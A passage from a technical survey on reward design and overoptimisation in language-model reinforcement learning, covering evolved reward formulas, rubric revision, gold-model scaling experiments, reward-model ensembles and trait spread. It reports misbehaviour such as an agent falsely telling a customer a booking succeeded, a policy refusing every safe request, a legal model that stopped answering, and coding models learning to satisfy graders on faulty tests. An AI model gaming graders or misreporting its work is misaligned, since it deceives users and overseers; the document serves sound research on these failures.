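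1. The proposer, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, writes eight formulas. Each combines four given measurements, g₁ to g₄, using numbers and arithmetic signs.
2. Each formula serves as the reward for training one policy on 80% of the training tasks.
3. Each policy attempts the other 20%, the validation split. Its success rate becomes the formula's score, and a formula that a computer cannot evaluate scores 0.
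4. GRPO makes formulas that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

The last step estimates the gradient

average of [v(φ) · ∇ log P(φ)]

where φ is a formula, v(φ) is its validation score and P(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes it. The derivative is with respect to the proposer's parameters, so nothing has to pass through the inner loop. DERL therefore gets a gradient from finished training runs alone, as search does.

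For agents that act in text-based environments, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task. The other three measurements are average step scores for the first, middle and last third of the attempt. The agent labels each action as exploration, planning or formatting, and a program checks whether the action fits its label. One formula that DERL found is

g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3

A person can check this reward by hand. Since every measurement lies between 0 and 1, a successful attempt earns at least 0.67 and a failed one at most 0.5. The formula also penalises correctly labelled actions near the end, which looks odd, but the designer can see the penalty and test the reward without it.

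The method has two versions. DERL-base starts every policy from the same model and ends with a single reward. DERL-full divides training into rounds, starts each round from the best policy of the previous one, and ends with a sequence of rewards. For both, the team then trained a new policy with the chosen reward or rewards and tested it on tasks that the search had not used.

ALFWorld contains household tasks, and ScienceWorld contains school science tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over four runs. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, and its figures come from its own paper.

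| Test tasks | Task success only | Average of the four measurements | RLVMR | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, new variants | 71.1% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| ALFWorld, new task types | 29.7% | 30.5% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1% | 37.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 98.2% |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 13.7% | 31.3% | 34.4% | 43.0% | 95.3% |
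| ScienceWorld, new task types | 10.9% | 18.0% | 26.5% | 30.1% | 31.3% |

DERL-base clearly beat the simple average on new task types. On three of the other four tests, their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The mathematics experiments show that bad weights can lower accuracy. The measurements check for a correct answer, an answer in a box, step markers such as "Step 1", and the correct answer anywhere in the text. After training on two sets of problems, GSM8K and MATH, the simple average raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.6% to 86.5% compared with rewarding correctness alone, but lowered it on the harder MATH from 58.8% to 55.8%. DERL-base reached 87.0% and 60.2% respectively. A correct answer adds only twice as much to the reward as the step markers under the simple average, but 11 times as much under one of DERL's formulas, g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄).

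### Random search and compute

Since the search trains dozens of policies, it might find a good reward even if the proposer learned nothing. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by giving three proposers the same budget of 56 policy trainings. The rewards they found led to the following accuracies, averaged over three training seeds:

| Source of the reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only, no search | 75.8% |
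| Random search with the untrained proposer | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown the previous step's scores | 77.2% |
| DERL-base | 79.2% |

Most of the gain therefore came from training the proposer. Halving the number of formulas per step to four gave the same 79.2%. These averages do not show how much the result would vary across repeats of the whole search. The team ran this comparison only on GSM8K, so it is unclear how well random search would do on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where DERL's gains were largest.

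DERL-base needed between 40 and 128 policy trainings per search. On ALFWorld, 128 trainings of 40 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training tasks) total about 51 times the 100 epochs used to train the final policy. DERL-full used about eight full trainings, plus one for the final policy. The baselines had no comparable budget for adjusting their weights.

### Does the proposer overfit?

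Cheng and colleagues claim that the proposer does not overfit the validation split, because average validation and test scores rose together over the outer steps. However, both averages would also rise if the proposer merely stopped writing broken formulas, and the one ALFWorld run whose formulas they list fits this explanation. In that run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 in the first step to 0.87 in the fourth. In the first step, four of the eight formulas scored close to zero and the other four averaged 0.88. By the fourth step, all eight worked, but the best score had risen only from 0.895 to 0.898.

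The scores are also too noisy to rank the working formulas reliably. The formula g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3 scored 0.859 in one step and 0.898 in another, and all the working formulas in the fourth step scored between 0.824 and 0.898. The proposer clearly learned to avoid failures, but this run gives little evidence that it learned which of the working formulas was best.

A direct test would compare each winning formula's validation score with its test score. The gap may well be small, since a formula has only a few adjustable numbers. For the final test, the team trained new policies and tested them on unused tasks, so the results also avoid the selection error that affected some of the simulator searches.

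A bigger concern is that the validation split contains the same types of task as the training split. On ScienceWorld, DERL-full succeeded on 95.3% of new variants of familiar task types but only 31.3% of new task types. Some loss is normal, and the policy trained on the simple average also fell, from 31.3% to 18.0%. But DERL-full's lead over DERL-base shrank from 52 points on the new variants to one point on the new task types.

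### Revising rubrics during training

DERL changes how the measurements combine, but people choose the measurements in advance. Other methods rewrite the criteria as the policy changes. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read several of the policy's answers to a question and wrote new criteria for their strengths and faults. For example, if the policy copied source text word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion could penalise copying.

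To limit the number of criteria, the method drops any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that training needs differences between scores. However, this filter can also remove a criterion that matters. For example, if none of the sampled answers asks a clarifying question, a new criterion for asking one is dropped because all the answers score the same on it, although criteria written before training remain. Training without the evolving criteria lowered average performance on the benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on.

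Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a more basic problem with rubrics. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The policy's reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit for asking.

To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 replies that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. Of the replies each grader had originally credited, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the deletion removed only generic statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The graders' decisions therefore depended only weakly on whether the required content was there.

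MetaRubric changes both the grading and the rubric. The grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another, as it could in a weighted sum. Between stages of training, the method also adjusts the weights. Criteria form groups by importance and by how they depend on the facts in the prompt, and each group's weight changes by the factor

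exp(η · [group's failure rate − average failure rate])

With a step size η of 0.5, if the policy fails a group 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, that group's weight rises by about 11% before the method applies its limits. The limits prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. They also reduce the damage if the policy keeps failing a criterion because the criterion is wrong.

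The method also rewrites vague criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the grader then agrees better with reference judgements on separate cases and a further check finds the meaning unchanged. This guards against rewriting the rubric to match whatever the policy already does.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over training on a fixed grader, depending on the model. On HealthBench-Hard, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. The two training methods differed in grading, weights, wording and training prompts, and MetaRubric added a separate reward for including relevant facts, so the comparison does not show how much revising the rubric contributed. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

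### Learning a rubric from known outcomes

When a program can check the true outcomes of some examples, a designer can use those examples to write a better rubric. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues did this for customer-service agents in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter grader judged recorded attempts using a generic rubric. A language model then read the attempts that the grader had misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and revised the rubric. The team kept the version whose judgments best matched the true outcomes of a separate set of attempts.

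In 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed, the generic rubric wrongly passed nine failures. The revised one wrongly passed six, a third fewer, although Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many. In all three corrected cases, the agent had wrongly told the customer that things were fine. In one, it reported a successful booking after the booking tool had returned an error. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. Overall agreement on the customer-service attempts rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

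This experiment tests a rubric for evaluation and does not train a policy on it. The rubric would be a poor reward, because six of the eight attempts it marked as passing were actually failures. A policy trained on it would be rewarded mostly for failures, and training would favour the kinds of failure that the grader missed most often.

### A learned grader behind readable rules

Readable rewards are much easier to correct. Mu and colleagues' first policy trained with human safety labels refused every safe request in their test set. This happened because only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team discovered the problem only after training a policy, and had to edit the data and refit the reward model. With rules, a designer can add a penalty for refusing safe requests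 and immediately see how the scores change.

Rules can also be more selective. The single bonus for clarifying questions described earlier raised the rate of asking from 10% to 80% on ambiguous requests, but also from 2% to 42% on clear ones. A rule could give the bonus only when a request has more than one plausible reading, but the grader would have to identify those requests correctly. If it misclassified one clear request in ten as ambiguous, the assistant would ask on about 6% of clear requests, compared with 2% without the bonus.

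The quality of the grader therefore limits how well the rules work. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. Under the same rules, policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces dependence on a learned grader by using ordinary programs to check criteria wherever possible. A program can check whether a reply is in the right language, but not whether a clarifying question is good.

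Even a perfect grader checks only what its rubric covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained policy could score higher on a rubric than the untrained policy, even though strong judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's replies. Better grading reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the rubric left out qualities such as factual precision and conciseness.

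## Language-model experiments on training too hard against a reward model

Proofs show that a reward can keep rising while true quality falls, but not how soon this happens with real language models. Measuring it with people would require new human judgements at every stage of many training runs. Researchers at OpenAI avoided this in 2022 by using a second reward model in place of the human judges, and most later experiments on overoptimisation follow their design.

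### A reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of replies, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
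2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learned from 90,000 of them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. The team optimised the replies against the proxy alone, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling.
4. The gold model scored the results at each stage, without influencing the optimisation.

The team measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 replies, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000. As the divergence grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

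### The fitted curves

Write d for the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: d · (a − c · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − c · log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimisation improves the gold score before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains, and c describes how strongly those errors lower the score. Both constants differ between the two methods.

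For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at d = a/c, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the maximum gain is 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Halving c would double the maximum gain and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

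The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. When the team compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning's gold score peaked higher.

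Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because they would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but never drop, in line with Kwa and colleagues' theorem on light-tailed errors.

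### More data and larger models

Larger proxies had a smaller c, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not raise it at all.

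Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

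### How far a given amount of data justifies moving

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and c depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simplified model of the problem to derive how far a given number of comparisons, say 50,000, justifies moving from the reference model.

In their model, each possible reply has a gold reward drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of all replies suitable. The designer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a divergence of at most K. The average gain in gold reward then satisfies

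gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the brackets is a separate limit. The highest of N random draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and picking it produces a divergence of about log N. A divergence limit of K therefore allows a choice among roughly e^K replies. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and contain no information about any other replies.

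Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p is 1% and M is 100,000, log(pM) is 6.9. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 9.2 and raise the ceiling on the gain by about 14%.

This does not give a designer a usable number, because nobody knows p for a real language model. The mathematics also leaves a wide range, since the gain proved to be achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which is only 1.5 in the same example. So the result is a better guide to how the budget should grow with the data than to where to set it.

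The curves also differ in shape, since Gao and colleagues' gold scores fall after the peak while the new bound only levels off. The proof assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each reply the best estimate of its gold reward that the comparisons allow. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so moving the policy too far brings no benefit but does no harm. A trained neural network has no such guarantee. The theorem therefore explains why limited data limit the gain, but the evidence for overoptimisation comes from experiments.

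In their own experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained ten versions of the smallest proxy on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. A curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and their statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). The evidence for the exact form was stronger with the larger proxies. With noisy labels, the √(log M) curve explained less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

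These fits are for the height of the peak. The team located each peak using the gold scores, so the fits do not show that a designer who followed the rule would stop in the right place. As an alternative to best-of-n, the team reweighted samples from the reference model using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and they did not train any policy.

### Penalties and early stopping

The usual defence against training too hard is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. Like early stopping, the penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers caution that other training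 settings might give a different result.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much the penalty reduces performance. They repeated the gold-model design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels, which is about how often human labellers disagree. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to keep the gold score from falling, and the final policy was clearly worse than the best one they could train by other means.

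Early stopping depends on knowing where the gold score peaks. As in the three-reply example, a designer can't tell this from the proxy's score, so a designer without a gold model needs people to compare the policy's current replies with its earlier ones at regular intervals.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste and colleagues mainly tested a different defence, an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. One model may make an error that the others don't. The researchers combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

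Suppose the five members score one reply 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another reply 1.5. The first reply has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. The second ranks higher if replies are compared by their lowest score, 1.5 to 1. It also ranks higher if 0.5 times the variance is subtracted from the mean, since the first reply drops to 0 and the second stays at 1.5.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores kept the gold score from falling for up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods only reduced the fall. Adding a KL penalty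 of 0.01 to either method, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented the fall with almost no loss of performance.

These results may overstate how well ensembles work, because a gold model's preferences are probably easier for similar networks to learn than human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. To vary how much ensemble members differed, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. An ensemble could then combine members with different pretraining or members that differed only in reward-model training.

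The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 replies, they gave their highest scores to different replies more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them.

The absolute level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so one model in an ensemble might score every reply to a prompt lower than the others do. The lowest score would then always come from that model. To discourage this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the fitting objective that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

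One experiment on summaries of Reddit posts used best-of-n with the largest reward models tested. An even larger reward model compared the resulting summaries with the starting policy's. The best-of-n summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

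Some errors survived even in those ensembles. An assistant trained to be helpful came to format about 50% of its replies as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

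Averaging an ensemble helps less when its members share errors. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of members can cut the variance by more than half.

Five reward models also take more computation to run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score and found that three scoring heads on one shared network recovered most of the benefit of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later variants, including some that average the parameters of several reward models and others that route each reply to specialised parts of one model. Sharing a network saves computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it makes the ensemble's members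 share more errors.

### Retraining on the replies that fool the reward model

Adversarial retraining refits the reward model to new labels, as in the manual loop described earlier, but the designer searches for replies that the reward model overrates. The list habit is a good candidate because the original comparisons contained few lists and no sign that people preferred them. A few hundred new pairs, each with the same content as a list and as prose, could give the reward model much more information about this preference than the original data did.

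It is hard to find the replies that the reward model overrates before the policy learns to produce them. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can reveal some of them, but not errors that all the models share. Training a policy and reading its output reveals those too, but each check takes a training run.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of refitting in general. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a reward model fitted to fresh labels for each, the gain becomes

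d · (a − c · log d + c · log k)

By this formula, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high, so ten rounds would give ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. It assumes that every new proxy has the same a and c as the first and that distances add up from round to round, but they tested neither assumption.

New rounds may be less useful than the formula implies if labellers also miss the errors that remain. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Fresh human labels offer some protection that self-labelling methods such as R2M lack. The gold-model experiments on penalties and ensembles did not include adversarial retraining, so they do not show how much further it would move the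 peak.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Starting with a better reward model might help avoid these problems, but an early benchmark that ranked reward models by accuracy was a poor guide to which were better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse trained policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One group of prompts has several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. On these, the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right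 answers.

The team first tested 113 reward models with best-of-n, using 16 replies per prompt. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. For this training, the benchmark mainly helped identify bad reward models. Among the reward models that suited the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results.

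Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had started from a different model than the policy or been trained on different kinds of prompts. The difference in starting model had the larger effect, even when both models came from the same version of Llama. Malik and colleagues therefore advise designers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

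For each of the 17 reward models, the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings. This choice would hide a late collapse in training that happened with some reward models but not others, so the flat results do not show that all 17 were equally resistant to overoptimisation.

### A legal assistant that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows that a crude reward can quickly ruin a policy. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words. The reward didn't depend on whether the response contained an answer or whether that answer was right. Because the reward was a hand-written formula, the experiment doesn't measure how often learned reward models fail in this way, but they can favour the same features.

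On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% after training. The share of replies that ended with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The replies that did contain such an answer were right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but there were only about 35 of them, and this figure fell on a smaller test set.

Cut-off replies may be a simpler explanation for most of what Sahoo and Shenk call strategic abstention. They prompted the model to put its answer at the end, but the software cut off every reply after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so the limit probably cut off many replies before the answer. Testing the trained model with a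 higher limit would settle the question, but the researchers have not yet done so.

They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under this reward. The proof assumes that a reply can have the same counts with or without an answer. But then a long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" earns as much as one that doesn't, so answering doesn't change the reward. Answering lowers the reward only when it makes a reply shorter or takes up space that citations and jargon could fill.

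A small bonus for correctness would not repair such a reward. A bare correct answer scored about −1.1 under the three counts, and the trained policy's replies averaged about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed 2.1 before a short correct answer earned more than a typical long reply that didn't receive the bonus. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest penalising missing answers, asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length below the token limit.

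The researchers had designed a separate score to detect replies that merely looked expert. It depended almost entirely on length, so it rose nearly to its maximum along with the reward and stopped distinguishing good replies from bad ones. A check on citations also failed, because all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from one set of replies had a plausible form, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

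### Limits of a learned judge

The gold-model experiments have a milder version of this problem, because a learned judge can share errors with the reward models it is meant to check.

| Study | Stand-in for the truth | Reward models tested | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
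| Coste and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 7 million to 1.3 billion, alone and in ensembles | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger reward model; separate judge model | 220 million to 3 billion, alone and in ensembles | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter reward model | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Best-of-n, reweighted samples |

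Eisenstein and colleagues could measure the effect because they evaluated outputs with both a reward model fitted to the same preference data as those under test and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. In reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluations showed more overoptimisation than the reward model's scores did. An experiment with a single gold model may therefore place the peak too late or miss a fall altogether.

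Gao and colleagues also point out a gap between what labellers choose and what they want. A reply can look right to a labeller and be wrong. A gold model fitted to such labels rewards replies for looking right, so the experiment counts a policy as successful if it has learned to produce replies that look right, even if they are wrong.

None of the four studies has an outer loop that retunes the reward toward a target behaviour. An experiment that added one would need a gold standard for the behaviour as well as for quality. For the clarifying-question assistant, a small classifier that detects questions could measure the behaviour, and a stronger judge, checked against human labels, could assess whether each question was needed. The outer loop would use only the classifier's results. If the judge's rating peaked and then fell while the classifier's results kept improving, the outer loop would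 be overoptimising against the classifier. A KL penalty on the policy might do little to prevent this, since the outer loop can raise the reward to compensate.

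## Language-model experiments on side effects of rewarding one behaviour

A reward can produce its target behaviour and also change the policy in other ways. Suppose the clarifying-question assistant now asks good questions at the right rate, according to both a classifier and a careful judge. It may also flatter users more than it used to, or give different medical advice, even if the score for asking has not been overoptimised.

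Some side effects arise because rewarded replies share other features, which training also makes more common. Others arise because a neural policy uses the same parameters for every request, so training on one kind of request changes the replies to other kinds. A designer can estimate the effect of shared features from a sample of replies, but the effect on other requests is harder to calculate, and most of the evidence about it comes from experiments.

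### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a quantitative framework for describing which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. The main concern is misaligned traits, such as a tendency to deceive. A developer who knows which part of training encourages deception can change that part, instead of waiting for deception to appear and training against it. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and the team wants measurements that can test them. The team reports verifying TSD empirically across training pipelines and models.

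An older formula, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, shows how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a toy policy with a limited set of prompts and replies:

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

Here s is a reply's trait score, for example 1 if it praises the user and 0 if it doesn't. T_t is the average trait score of the policy's replies after t training steps, and ω_t is the factor by which the next step multiplies a reply's probability. The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to gain probability. In biology the equation has a second term, for differences between parents and offspring. That term is zero here because the same reply to the same prompt always has the same trait score.

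Suppose 60% of the assistant's clarifying questions begin by praising the user's request, compared with 20% of its direct answers. When it asks on 10% of ambiguous requests, 6% of all its replies are questions with praise and 18% are answers with praise, so the total is 24%. A reward that raises the rate of asking to 80% multiplies the probability of each question by 8 and that of each answer by 0.22. The covariance is then

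8 · 0.06 + 0.22 · 0.18 − 0.24 = 0.28

and praise rises from 24% to 52% of replies, although the reward doesn't depend on praise at all.

The reward curve does not reveal such side effects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a set of experiments that varied which replies had the trait while keeping each reply's chance of earning reward the same. The trait changed differently across these experiments, even though the reward followed the same course each time.

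Covariance can also separate the effects of different parts of a reward. As in the earlier covariance formula for hypergradients, reward differences that are small compared with β change a trait's rate by about 1/β times their covariance with the trait. If the reward is a sum of parts, this covariance is the sum of the parts' covariances. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for asking and a preference model that scores replies with praise 0.005 higher. Starting from the untrained assistant, the bonus raises the rate of praise by about 0.4 percentage points and the preference model raises it by about 0.9. A designer who wants less praise should therefore correct the preference model first, even though the bonus is twice the preference model's score difference for praise.

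The Price equation necessarily gives the right total when the change in every reply's probability is known, but it doesn't predict those changes. The toy setting is small enough to list every pair of prompt and reply, but a language model's replies have to be sampled. The result also applies only to the prompts included in the covariance, so a calculation on ambiguous film questions can't show what happens with medical advice.

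### Good behaviour that spreads

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. The researchers built realistic conversations that test for particular traits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* lists the traits as truthfulness, epistemic humility, transparency in reasoning, fairness, concern for human well-being and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). The conversations covered fields such as healthcare, education, law and engineering, and made up only a small share of the data in an otherwise regular reinforcement-learning run.

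The resulting model did better than a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 evaluations, which included tests of deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, health and mental health. If the training had no effect and each evaluation were an independent coin flip, 44 improvements would be almost five standard deviations above the expected 26.5. Evaluations of similar traits tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The count does not measure the size of the improvements, since a gain of half a point counts as much as a gain of 20.

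In a more informative test, the team varied the field that the trait conversations covered. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on evaluations of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. When the team left out health and science, the model still improved on health benchmarks. The model therefore can't have learned only what to say in the situations it practised. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces basic patterns of behaviour that apply in many fields.

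Alternatively, the model may have learned a style that judge models rate highly, such as careful hedging, which would raise scores in every field where a similar judge is used. According to The Decoder, the improvements held across different evaluation methods, which makes this explanation less likely. Human ratings of replies matched for style would test it directly.

The team also tried to undo the training. Adversarial prompts that badly destabilised the baseline affected the new model much less, and preliminary evidence suggested that fine-tuning on harmful examples eroded the traits less. The model followed helpful instructions as readily as before. The researchers call this combination selective persistence. It is useful if the traits are the right ones, but it could make mistakes harder to correct if a designer chose a bad target or the reward also encouraged an unwanted trait.

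### Learning to look for the grader

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Some of these tasks are faulty because the tests are impossible to pass honestly or can be passed without doing the work. Training on them can reward a model for working out what the grader checks and satisfying that, a pattern known as reward-seeking.

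Redwood Research uses its behavioral selection model to explain how such a pattern could take hold. Training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How common the pattern becomes also depends on how likely it was before training. The formula for the best policy has the same structure, because it multiplies a starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward.

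Suppose a coding model can either solve each task as intended, which earns the reward on 90% of tasks, or find out what the grader checks, which earns it on 95% because some of the tests are faulty. If β is 0.01, the difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the second approach by e⁵, or about 148. A model that took the second approach 1% of the time before training would take it 60% of the time afterwards. If all the tests were sound and both approaches earned the same reward, the rate would stay at 1%.

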